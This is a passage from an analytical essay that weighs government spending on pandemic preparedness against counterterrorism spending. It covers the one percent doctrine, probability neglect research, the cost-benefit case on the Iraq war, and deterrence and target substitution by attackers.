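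France went through the same cycle with masks. During the 2009 influenza pandemic its health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 1.7 billion of them, most of which went unused, and the purchase damaged her career. The state later failed to replace old stock, and by early 2020 its reserve had fallen to about 117 million surgical masks. Hospitals soon ran short.

Rarity alone cannot explain why governments neglect a threat, because they sometimes pay to prevent rare disasters. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made the largest banks hold more capital against future losses. The National Academy of Medicine commission noted that one rule, which applied to 27 banks, had direct costs of about $17 billion. That is almost four times the amount the commission wanted spent each year on preparing for pandemics.

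COVID-19 led to the largest plans. The Biden administration's proposal of September 2021 would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, and its budget request for 2023 included $88 billion over five years. Congress approved neither, but at the end of 2022 it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic policy and gave health agencies new duties but provided little of the requested money.

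In 2025 the four agencies received $6.7 billion for countermeasures against every kind of health emergency, from influenza to nuclear fallout. That is less than the TSA alone costs. ASPR acknowledges that appropriations for this work "have never been sufficient" to meet all its requirements.

Preparedness needs regular funding because it has to be maintained. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), set up in 2006, pays companies to develop emergency drugs and vaccines and makes the first purchases. The national stockpile then has to store the products and replace them when they expire. Up to eleven more products are due to move into the stockpile by 2029, but the stockpile's budget has not kept pace. ASPR warns that some products with no commercial market may disappear, and the government would lose its investment in them.

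### Cuts and requests since 2025

In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled COVID-19 emergency grants that states and cities were still using, arguing that the pandemic was over. Abramsky (2026) reports in *Experts Sound the Alarm* that states and local communities have lost an estimated $11.4 billion since January 2025. The final loss may be smaller because a federal judge blocked the cancellations in May 2025 in the states that had sued.

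The administration was right that the emergency had ended, but states were using some of the money to prepare for the next one. Mississippi lost $230 million. Its state health officer, Daniel Edney, says in Trust for America's Health's *Underfunded and Under Strain* (2026) that the department had been modernising its data systems and rebuilding what the pandemic had worn down. He says no federal official asked what the money was for, and he compares the cut to halting work on a house before it has walls or a roof. If that comparison is right, the government wasted some of the money it had already spent.

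The administration also cancelled vaccine contracts. In May 2025 it withdrew up to $766 million in awards to Moderna for vaccines against pandemic influenza, including bird flu. In August it began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. But manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines for a new virus faster than most older kinds, and the break-even calculation suggests saving even a few weeks would be worth a great deal.

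Congress largely protected the regular budgets. The CDC's core funding for 2026 is $9.227 billion, 0.2 percent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), although inflation makes the real cut larger. In ASPR's April operating plan (2026), hospital preparedness grants stayed at $240 million and the agency's total budget rose slightly to $3.69 billion. Critics who speak of deep cuts are referring more to emergency money and cancelled contracts than to annual appropriations.

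The administration's own documents conflict over BARDA's funding. The July estimate puts BARDA's 2027 need at $13.7 billion, nearly eight times the $1.8 billion the president requested for 2026. But according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*, the president wants to cut BARDA's budget line by $395.6 million, about $105 million of which would move to another line to pay its staff. More money would also not settle how to spend it. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supplies at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the July estimate lacks a cohesive plan of action.

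Britain has done more on planning. In the autumn of 2025 its government ran Exercise Pegasus, the country's first full-scale pandemic exercise in nearly a decade. An exercise costs little compared with a stockpile, but it helps only if someone fixes the problems it exposes.

### A treaty without its annex

National budgets cover only part of the problem, because an outbreak that one country fails to detect can harm all the others. When a poor country pays for better surveillance, most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. *Global health 2050* concludes that finance ministries, particularly in countries with small populations, may reasonably see little gain in paying for it. Each country may be acting sensibly even though the world as a whole underprepares.

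The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to improve that bargain. The WHO's member states adopted it at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, and it will be legally binding on the countries that join. But they postponed its most contested part, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and sixty must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

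Negotiators missed their first deadline and agreed on 1 May 2026 that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). Their September talks were calm but still stuck on basic points, such as which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November, negotiators committed to finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The extra time may produce a better text, but seven years after COVID-19 emerged, the main international reform it prompted has no legal force.

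### The country that ranked first

The break-even calculation shows how much good preparedness would have to do, but not whether it does that much. The hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim that it does is the record of the United States in 2020. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, against an average of 40.2, and Britain ranked second. Both countries then suffered far more deaths from covid-19 than many countries with lower scores.

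Abbey, Khalifa, Oduwole and colleagues (2020) compared the index with early COVID-19 outcomes in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and found that it had not predicted them. A larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no clear link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. However, countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level might have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 percent.

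Ledesma, Isaac, Dowell and colleagues (2023) found more support for the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They argued that earlier comparisons were biased against well-prepared countries, which tend to have older populations and to record deaths more fully. When they used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. Some of them had worked on the index, but the correction is sensible. It does not fully settle the dispute, because the 2022 study also allowed for age and under-reporting, though it measured different outcomes.

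None of these studies can show what an extra dollar spent on preparedness achieves, since countries with high scores differ from the rest in many other ways. But their results make it unlikely that capacity alone determined how countries fared. *Global health 2050* reports that excess deaths in the 30 most populous countries ranged from 3.8 percent of normal mortality in Japan to 26 percent in Russia. The differences were greatest in 2020, when several East Asian governments, some of which had experience with SARS, moved early to isolate infected people. The report repeats a description of February 2020 as a lost month in the West.

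The United States lost that month partly because of errors that a larger budget would not have prevented. The CDC sent out faulty test kits and took weeks to correct them. Federal agencies were still unsure who was in charge, months after Crimson Contagion had exposed the problem. The index had ranked the country 175th for access to health care, a serious weakness, but strong scores for laboratories and plans outweighed it in the total.

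Even so, how much a country spends is hard to separate from how well it uses the money. Testing and contact tracing depend on local health departments, whose federal preparedness funds had shrunk for years. The United States also did best at developing vaccines, the task that depended most directly on money. It paid for research and bought vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and several safe and effective ones were ready in under a year. *Global health 2050* warns that a vaccine for the next pandemic may take longer or never arrive, and that most deaths could come in the first three to six months. Much of the case for spending therefore rests on surveillance and early containment, which also require officials to act on what they learn.

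*Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (Stein, 2026) reports that more than half of US states have changed their public health powers since the pandemic, and that some have weakened them in response to anger over lockdowns, school closures and mandates. The critics had some grounds. *Global health 2050* finds that many countries protected young children too strictly, which harmed them greatly, while failing elderly people in institutions. Narrower powers could prevent such strict measures for children, but they could also delay the isolation of the first cases in an outbreak, when speed matters most.

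The charge of neglect is strongest for cheap measures that governments have repeatedly started and then dropped, such as tracking animal viruses, replacing expired stock and building data systems. These measures cost little compared with even the lowest estimates of the expected loss, and abandoning them wastes the money already spent. The charge is weaker for the full sums that health agencies request, because nobody has shown what the last few billion dollars would achieve. A country could spend all of that money and still do badly if its leaders delayed their response by another month.

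## The one percent doctrine and probability neglect

Governments may overspend on a threat because they react to how bad a disaster would be and give little weight to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. It is usually described as a mistake, but a journalist reported that the US vice president had recommended something close to it as policy for terrorism.

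### A briefing in November 2001

In November 2001 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, on a meeting in Kandahar, Afghanistan, between al-Qaeda's leaders and Pakistani nuclear scientists. Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met the scientists a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a 2006 book and read a passage from it in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". He added that it was not about analysis or "finding a preponderance of evidence".

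The fear had some basis. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* quotes a 1998 interview in which bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. In October 2001 a source code-named Dragon Fire told American intelligence that al-Qaeda had a small Soviet nuclear bomb in New York. The report was false, but officials could not rule it out at the time, according to *Nuclear Terrorism*, a talk published by the Carnegie Council.

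Suskind told an interviewer in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that the remark guided policy for years and made mere suspicion the standard for action. His account is not neutral. The book describes a struggle between the CIA and Cheney, and a Commonweal review calls Tenet its hero and notes that readers see events through his eyes. Cheney's words are therefore second-hand, and their influence on later decisions is Suskind's interpretation.

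Taken literally, the remark was also narrower than Suskind's doctrine, which is that the government should act as if the catastrophe itself were certain. Cheney was talking about the chance that the scientists were helping, not the chance that a bomb would go off. Al-Qaeda would still have had to obtain nuclear material, build a weapon and smuggle it to a target. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance of success, an attack would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance even with the scientists' help. On this reading, Cheney only wanted the CIA to investigate the scientists as if they were guilty, which would have been cheap and sensible.

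### Three ways to treat a small chance

People often confuse three ways of dealing with an unlikely disaster. One is to multiply the harm by its probability, which gives the expected loss. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, give the example of an attack that would kill 500,000 people and has a 1 percent chance each year. The expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, which is a good reason to spend a lot on prevention. They would give this loss extra weight if people mind one mass disaster more than the same number of separate deaths.

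At the usual value of $6.5 million per life, 5,000 deaths come to $32.5 billion, the most a government should spend each year to eliminate the danger. If it treats the attack as certain, that limit rises a hundredfold to $3.25 trillion, more than forty times the $75 billion a year in extra domestic security spending that Mueller and Stewart judged excessive.

Another approach, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It ignores probabilities, but it requires looking at the worst outcome of every option, including the option of acting.

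Someone who ignores probability reacts to the disaster they have in mind and may overlook the disasters that their reaction could cause. The one percent doctrine makes ignoring probability a rule once the chance of a catastrophe reaches 1 percent.

Suppose a government suspects that a hostile state will give terrorists a nuclear weapon. If the government waits, there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people. If it invades, it removes that danger, but the war kills 10,000. The choice becomes harder if an invasion might let terrorists seize a weapon in the chaos.

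| Situation | Expected deaths if it waits | Expected deaths if it invades | Choice by expected loss | Choice by maximin | Choice by the one percent doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5,000 | 10,000 | Wait | Invade | Invade |
| Invading also has a 1% chance of an attack that kills 500,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | Wait | Wait | No answer |
| The same, but waiting has a 5% chance of the attack | 25,000 | 15,000 | Invade | Wait | No answer |

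The government can't use the doctrine to choose in the last two rows because it would have to treat the attack as certain whether it invaded or not. If it broke the tie by counting the 10,000 war deaths, it would wait, even if the chance of the attack were 50 percent if it waited and only 1 percent if it invaded. Of the three methods, only expected loss accounts for that difference.

### The war in Iraq

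In September 2002 the Bush administration adopted a security strategy that called for acting against threats before they had fully formed, even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Stern and Wiener argue that this was the precautionary principle applied to terrorism. Environmentalists had long used that principle to argue that governments should act against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for proof. Its stronger forms also shift the burden of proof, so that a company must show that its chemical is safe.

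The United States and Britain shifted the burden of proof in the same way, requiring Saddam Hussein to show that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. An essay in the London Review of Books (2004) described Tony Blair's case for war in these terms. Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector, said his team had found only that Iraq could not account for some weapons, and that the Bush administration had taken this to mean they existed. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its stocks soon after the 1991 Gulf War.

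Whether the Iraq war could be justified depended on how likely an attack was, the analysis that Cheney reportedly set aside. In 2002 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that the war would cost the United States between $99 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade, not counting deaths. If there was a 1 percent chance over that decade that an Iraqi weapon would kill 500,000 Americans, removing the danger was worth $32.5 billion, about a third of Nordhaus's lowest estimate. If the chance was 1 percent every year, ten years of protection was worth about $325 billion, within his range. If the government treated the attack as certain, removing the danger was worth $3.25 trillion, far more than his highest estimate.

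A later estimate that Stern and Wiener cite, which includes deaths and injuries, puts the costs of the Iraq war by 2005 at $428 billion, against $116 billion saved by no longer having to contain Saddam Hussein and by ending his killings. The estimate excludes any effect on terrorism. To make up the $312 billion difference, the war would have had to lower the chance of an attack killing 500,000 people by nearly ten percentage points.

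The war also created new dangers, which Stern and Wiener call countervailing risks. It could help al-Qaeda recruit, tie down troops needed elsewhere and make other countries less likely to believe the next warning. It could also scatter the weapons it was meant to seize. After the invasion, Iraqi officials reported the theft of 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had put under seal. The risk of scattering weapons would have been greater if Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction, so even proof that it had them would not have settled whether to invade.

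Iraq is not a pure example of the doctrine, because officials did not say the chance was only 1 percent. Tenet told President Bush that the case that Iraq had weapons was a "slam dunk". If Bush believed him, the main error was in the estimate. But a government that has already decided on its response has little reason to check its estimates. The Senate intelligence committee found that the CIA told its collectors to look for details of programmes it assumed to exist, but never told them to find out whether Iraq had the weapons.

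### Acting before there is proof

Cheney was right not to wait for a preponderance of evidence, meaning a probability above 50 percent. By the time the CIA could prove that al-Qaeda had a bomb, it might have been too late to stop an attack. American intelligence had also underestimated weapons programmes many times, from the Soviet Union's in 1949 to India's and Pakistan's in 1998, and it had just failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September.

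How likely an attack must be to justify a measure depends on the measure's cost, and break-even analysis can estimate that threshold. Take again an attack that would do $3.25 trillion of harm. A measure that costs $1 billion and removes half of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is at least 0.06 percent. Questioning the scientists, pressing Pakistan to guard its nuclear material and tracking al-Qaeda's purchases would probably all have met that test. A war that costs $300 billion and removes half of the risk is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 18 percent. One percent is therefore too high a threshold for cheap measures and far too low for a war.

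The best defence of the doctrine is that nobody could do this calculation, because nobody knew the probabilities. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, suggest that people may face "ignorance" about terrorism rather than uncertainty, since they cannot even list everything that might happen. The Cato Institute's *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008), which criticises precaution in American defence policy, concedes that cost-benefit analysis needs information that is often unavailable. Some philosophers think maximin is reasonable in such cases, while others say a government should still make its best guess.

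Officials who know little about a threat are justified in gathering more information and taking affordable, reversible steps. They aren't justified in treating the threat as certain, because they know just as little about the dangers of acting. In 2003 nobody could reliably estimate the chance that invading Iraq would scatter weapons or lead to years of insurgency. A shorter article from the Cato Institute similarly objects that precaution can exchange "an uncertain risk for a sure one".

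Stern and Wiener propose that a White House office review the costs, benefits and side effects of major counterterrorism measures before the government adopts them, as one has done for health and environmental rules since 1981. Such a review could delay urgent action, but there was time for one before the war in Iraq, because the Bush administration spent months preparing for it.

### The evidence for probability neglect

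Cheney's reported rule was deliberate, whereas probability neglect is a tendency ordinary people are supposed to share. The evidence for it comes mostly from small experiments. The best known is in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which asked people to imagine an experiment in which they might lose $20 or receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Some were told the chance was 1 percent and others 99 percent. All then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

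| Possible outcome | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the chance rose ninety-ninefold, the payment rose eighteenfold for the money but by less than 50 percent for the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee explain the difference by arguing that probability influences people's choices less when the outcome stirs strong feelings.

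In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009), Zeckhauser and Sunstein found a similar result when they asked 67 Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and the description was either plain or gruesome. With the plain description, the average answer was $241 for the larger risk and $59 for the smaller. With the gruesome one, the averages were $250 and $212. But each group had only 13 to 20 students, who had to choose from a few fixed amounts up to "$800 or more".

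They also asked 70 students how much money they would want for a real shock. The median for a shock that same day was $50 whether the chance was 1 percent or 100 percent. The average was nearly twice as high for the certain shock, but a few extreme answers made the averages unreliable. Zeckhauser and Sunstein found no significant difference, but one of the groups had only 12 students, so they could easily have missed a real one.

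In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and colleagues (1993) found that people offered to pay more for hypothetical flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause, although the broader policy would also pay out after a terrorist attack. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think the word "terrorism" brings a vivid disaster to mind and crowds out thoughts about its probability. But naming terrorism may instead make an attack seem more likely, in which case people are misjudging the probability rather than ignoring it.

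A survey from the month of Cheney's briefing suggests that people did think about probability. In *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) asked 973 Americans to estimate their chances of harm from terrorism and from ordinary dangers over the next year. Only the terrorism estimates varied with whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center.

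The one large attempt to repeat part of Rottenstreich and Hsee's work failed. In another of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss, but when there was only a 1 percent chance of winning, 70 percent did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this experiment with 7,218 people and found that 51 percent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

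*Many Labs 2* did not repeat the shock experiment, and fear of pain may work differently from the appeal of a kiss. *Money does not stink* used actual bad smells and losses of money that people considered equally unpleasant, and found that the smells changed how people took risks. Strong feelings probably weaken the influence of probability in some cases, but the evidence doesn't show that fearful people ignore it altogether.

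In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) extends the idea from individuals to governments. He argues that terrorists exploit probability neglect to create more fear than the danger warrants, and that the law often responds to that fear. Officials may share the public's fear or simply give voters what they want. This is plausible, but an experiment on students' willingness to pay cannot show how much of a government's budget comes from fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that reducing fear is itself a benefit, so a visible measure may be worth something even if it stops few attacks. That could justify some airport guards, but it would hardly justify spending $75 billion a year.

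### Why pandemics did not get the same treatment

Pandemics were a better candidate for the one percent doctrine than a terrorist bomb. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, so officials could estimate the chance of another at well above 1 percent a year. Yet the Bush administration never budgeted for a pandemic as if it were certain. In 2005 President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for one. COVID-19 may cost the United States $16 trillion, and if a pandemic that costly were certain to come next year, a programme that cut the damage by a tenth would be worth $1.6 trillion.

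The amount requested was reasonable for a danger that might not come, which suggests that officials weighed this risk in the ordinary way. The administration was also willing to wait for better evidence on climate change, citing scientific uncertainty when it rejected the Kyoto Protocol. It did not apply the doctrine to every nuclear threat either. The briefing was about Pakistani scientists, and Pakistan already had nuclear weapons, but the United States invaded Iraq.

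No government could apply the doctrine to everything. Many disasters have at least a 1 percent chance of happening over some period, and a state that prepared for each as if it were certain would soon run out of money. Whether a threat meets the threshold also depends on the period, which Cheney's reported remark did not specify. A pandemic with a 0.6 percent chance each year falls below the threshold over one year but above it over two. Officials therefore need some other criterion to choose which threats the doctrine covers.

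Probability neglect is also only a partial explanation. A pandemic can kill people in ways as frightening as any terrorist attack, so a public that ignored probability should have demanded huge spending on vaccines too. Neglect can lead governments to overspend on a threat that people already fear, but it does not determine which threat they fear.

Neglecting small probabilities can also lead people to do nothing. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, describe a model in which people treat any risk below a certain probability as zero. American insurers, though professionals with money at stake, behaved much like this before 2001. A bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 killed six people and cost insurers $725 million, yet they kept covering terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at almost no extra charge. Within a few months of the 2001 attacks,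 they were excluding it from many policies or charging very high prices.

Whether people treat a small chance of disaster as nothing or as a certainty must depend on something other than the disaster's size or probability. One influence may be whether someone else is to blame for the risk. In an experiment that Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, people felt more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements, even when the risk and the possible harm were the same. The difference was about as large as the effect of raising the risk 4,000-fold. The one percent doctrine also began with suspicion of particular people. In Iraq, the United States could demand that Saddam Hussein prove his innocence, but there is nobody to suspect when a virus has not yet emerged.

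## A human adversary

Terrorists mean to cause harm and can adapt by looking for gaps in a country's defences, whereas a virus evolves without intentions or plans. This difference might raise spending on terrorism because people mind deliberate killings more than other deaths, or because an opponent who can plan gives governments sound reasons to spend. People do seem to react more strongly to terrorism, but not nearly strongly enough to explain the difference in spending. An opponent's ability to plan is a good reason for some kinds of security but a reason against others.

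### How much people mind intended deaths

The most direct evidence is a survey that Viscusi published in 2009, which Robinson and colleagues describe. Viscusi reminded 1,108 Americans how many people had died in the attacks of 11 September, then asked them to choose between a policy that prevented deaths from terrorist attacks and one that prevented deaths from traffic accidents. The two policies cost the same but saved different numbers of lives. Other questions compared natural disasters with traffic accidents in the same way. The answers show how many deaths of one kind people treat as equal to one death of another kind.

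Survey respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death, even after Viscusi adjusted for how likely they thought each danger was. But they valued it about the same as preventing a traffic death. Traffic deaths are rarely intentional, so a human adversary can't be the only reason people value preventing some deaths more than others. Self-interest may have raised the value of traffic safety, since most people are more likely to die on the road than in an attack. Respondents valued preventing terrorism deaths about as highly despite the lower personal risk, which suggests some premium for terrorism, though the survey can't show how large.

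The gap between terrorism and natural disasters could also arise because people place a low value on disaster victims. In Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*, Viscusi partly attributes the gap to dread and the lack of control people feel over terrorism, but also to a suspicion that some disaster victims took more risks because they expected help afterwards. Hardly anyone thinks that of people who catch a new influenza virus, so the two-to-one ratio may not apply to pandemics. Robinson and colleagues add that the reminder of 11 September may have influenced the answers.

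Murder is a better test than terrorism of whether intention affects how much people value preventing a death, because it is just as deliberate but much more familiar. Robinson and colleagues summarise a 2006 British survey in which 145 people compared various ways of dying with a pedestrian accident. Respondents valued preventing a death from murder, drowning, a house fire or several kinds of accident 0.8 to 1.9 times as much as preventing a pedestrian death. The figure was 8.7 for rail accidents and 5.8 for fires in public places, but Robinson and colleagues distrust both because the sample was small and people probably paid too little attention to the size of the risk. Even so, the survey gives no sign that intention alone makes people value preventing a death many times more.

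Doubling the value placed on a life would also not explain what the United States spent. On the more generous of the earlier estimates, the new domestic security measures cost about thirteen times that doubled value for each life they saved.

Intention may matter more when people think about what the government should do. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman asked 3,000 Americans to compare pairs of dangers from a list of 100. They ranked terrorism third for federal spending, although they knew it killed few people and ranked it 51st for deaths. They also ranked it second for unfairness to its victims, behind child abuse, and second for the government's responsibility to prevent it, behind nuclear war. Across all 100 dangers, unfairness and responsibility predicted people's spending priorities much better than harm did.

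In a follow-up survey of 500 people, the main reasons for calling a danger unfair included deliberate harm, severe pain and the victims' lack of control. If Friedman is right, voters who want more spent on fighting terrorism do so because they think some deaths are worse than others, not because they misjudge the risk. A cost-benefit analysis that counts all deaths equally would miss this. But the data are correlational, and Friedman accepts that people may call a danger unfair to justify a policy they already support for other reasons.

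People ranked cancer and heart disease as the top two spending priorities and war only 24th, below diabetes and HIV/AIDS, so having a human enemy was not enough to put a danger near the top. They also said that the government had more responsibility for dangers that affect many citizens and that citizens can't fight alone, which describes pandemics at least as well as terrorism. These views could support a large counterterrorism budget, but they don't explain why pandemic preparedness gets so little money.

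### Terrorists, germs and earthquakes

If an enemy were what mattered, people would fear a terrorist attack much more than an accident, whether the cause was an explosion or a disease. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the risk researcher William Burns examined this by surveying students at a university in San Diego County. Each student read one of sixteen versions of a story about a disaster at a local theme park. Some versions described terrorist attacks and others described accidents or ordinary crimes, and each group included both explosions and releases of an infectious disease. The versions also varied the motive, the victims, the number of casualties, whether the terrorists killed themselves and whether an accident involved negligence.

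Terrorism strongly affected how the students said they would react, but so did whether the event was an explosion or a disease. Suicide and negligence had the next largest effects, followed by motive and victims. The number of casualties, which ranged from none to 495, made little difference once Burns and Slovic had accounted for the other factors. In scenarios without terrorists, motive separated an accident from a deliberate crime, and it mattered less than either terrorism or disease. The students may therefore have been reacting more to terrorism in particular than to intention in general.

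Public fear of disease counts against a simple explanation based on human enemies. The slides in *Public Response* (Burns, 2009) place biological and radiological threats above explosions among the likely causes of the greatest fear. A public this afraid of disease should also have pressed for protection against epidemics. But every disease in the student survey came from a sudden release in one place, not from a natural outbreak that begins abroad and grows over several months. The students' answers may therefore be weak evidence of how people react to a pandemic that has not yet arrived.

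*The Diffusion of Fear* (Burns and Slovic, 2008) used the survey in a computer simulation of a city with a million adults. 500 people die in each of three scenarios: an anthrax attack, a bombing and an accidental propane explosion. Two months later, 44 percent of the city is still fearful after the anthrax attack, 24 percent after the bombing and 20 percent after the accident. The anthrax figure matches a national survey taken two months after 11 September, though that survey may have measured fear differently.

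The simulation illustrates the claim that enemies cause more fear but can't test it, because Burns and Slovic built much of the difference into the inputs. They scored each event for how strongly it signalled further danger, giving anthrax 1, the bomb 0.8 and the propane explosion 0.3. The scores came from the survey and from conversations with emergency workers. They also relied on their own judgement for many other inputs, such as the length of the investigations (60, 30 and 10 days). Even with these assumptions, the bomb leaves only slightly more people fearful after two months than the propane explosion does.

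A comparison with a natural disaster showed a clearer difference. Burns's *RDD Attack on Los Angeles* describes a study in which a nationwide panel read about two disasters. In one, a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, killed 180 people in the city's financial district. In the other, an earthquake killed 195. In both, the authorities would declare the area safe after thirty days. The bomb worried the panel much more and made them more reluctant to visit Los Angeles or do business there.

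But unlike the earthquake, the bomb left radiation as well as having an enemy behind it. People were especially reluctant to buy products it might have contaminated, and a radioactive accident could have had a similar effect. People also fear nuclear waste more than radon, even though nobody stores nuclear waste to hurt anyone. Robinson and colleagues also summarise a survey of 1,013 Americans in which blame was among the qualities that influenced choices between programmes such as controlling radon in homes and banning smoking at work. Having someone to blame seems to matter even when nobody intended the harm.

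Fear causes real economic losses, which a government may reasonably spend money to prevent. Burns estimated that for every dollar of output lost directly to the dirty bomb, Los Angeles would lose about $15 more as customers stayed away, workers demanded higher wages and investors demanded higher returns. The estimate is uncertain, as preliminary results in Burns's 2009 slides put the increase from these effects at only 155 percent, about a tenth as much. Burns modelled only the bomb, so the $15 figure doesn't show that an earthquake would have caused smaller losses. SARS also caused heavy losses of this kind without an enemy.

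Fear of an enemy does not seem to last unusually long, either. According to estimates in Burns's slides, the effect of the 2005 bombings on London's train passengers halved in about 45 days, and the effect of 11 September on American air travel halved in about 90. Investors' fear in the 2008 financial crisis, which no enemy caused, halved in about 65 days. Public alarm that fades within months can't by itself explain why the airport screeners stayed for twenty-five years.

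### When an opponent is a good reason to spend

Governments also have reasons besides fear to treat an enemy differently from a disease. A guard who could stop an attack may deter attackers from trying, whereas a stock of vaccine doesn't affect whether a new virus emerges. Deterrence can work through the threat of punishment or the likelihood of failure. Someone who plans to die in an attack has little reason to fear prison, but may not want to die in an attack that fails. The people who pay for the attack or shelter its planners usually have something to lose, so they may be deterred by the threat of punishment.

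Attackers who find one target guarded can choose another, which economists call substitution. Suppose a group attacks either an airport or a railway station once a year. A successful attack would do $400 million of harm at the airport or $300 million at the station. Without guards, an attack on either has an 80 percent chance of success. The group knows these figures and chooses the target where it can expect to do more harm.

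| Guards at the airport | Chance that an airport attack succeeds | Expected harm at the airport if attacked | Target the group chooses | Expected harm to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $320 million | Airport | $320 million |
| Light | 60% | $240 million | Either | $240 million |
| Heavy | 20% | $80 million | Station | $240 million |

Heavy guarding at the airport averts only $80 million a year, because the group goes to the station instead. An analyst who looked only at the airport would put the figure at $240 million. If the heavy guards cost $100 million, that analyst would think them worthwhile, even though they cost more than they save. Light guards would achieve just as much for the country. Any further spending at the airport is overreaction, even though it makes the airport safer.

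Real attackers are less flexible than this. They may lack the skills for a different attack, or they may care about a particular target. The shoe and underwear bombers still chose airliners after the United States had tightened aviation security. This suggests that some attackers would rather change their method than their target. If so, guarding the target is worth more than the example implies.

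Substitution least reduces the value of measures that work before the attackers have chosen a target. If the police catch the group during planning half the time, the expected harm without guards falls from $320 million to $160 million, wherever the group meant to strike. Substitution also matters less when the alternatives are much less harmful. Terrorists who can't obtain nuclear material may turn to ordinary explosives, but the loss would be far smaller. Reinforced cockpit doors help in a similar way, by making it much harder to turn an airliner into a missile. The case for guards at ordinary buildings is weakest, since no country can protect every crowded place.

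Past attacks are also a worse guide to future ones when the opponent can plan. Robinson and colleagues note that the Department of Homeland Security often uses break-even analysis because it can't predict how its policies will change the likelihood of an attack. They also cite a few studies suggesting that people will pay more to avoid a danger whose probability is unclear, though at most about twice as much. This is a reason for some extra caution about both terrorism and new viruses, since estimates of the annual chance of another pandemic like COVID-19 differ severalfold.

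Another argument, which City Journal used to defend the American response, is that weakness invites attack. If an attack goes unanswered, others may conclude that they can strike with little risk of punishment, so the harm from doing nothing includes the later attacks. Suppose that restraint after 11 September would have raised the chance of a similar attack by five percentage points a year for ten years. At $200 billion for each attack, the expected loss would have been $100 billion. That would have justified a substantial military campaign against al-Qaeda, but not $1.8 trillion of war spending. The argument also assumes that the attackers want to avoid retaliation. If they hope to draw their enemy into a long war, a costly response helps them do it.

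Guarding one building may send attackers to the building next door, whereas vaccinating one person often makes the neighbours safer too. Viruses can evolve to escape a vaccine, so protection may not last, but containing an outbreak early in one country does not divert the virus to another. For measures that protect particular places or people, the strategic argument therefore tends to favour pandemic preparedness. It supports more counterterrorism spending mainly for intelligence, countering nuclear and biological weapons, and deterring those who organise attacks.

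### Anthrax and the money that followed

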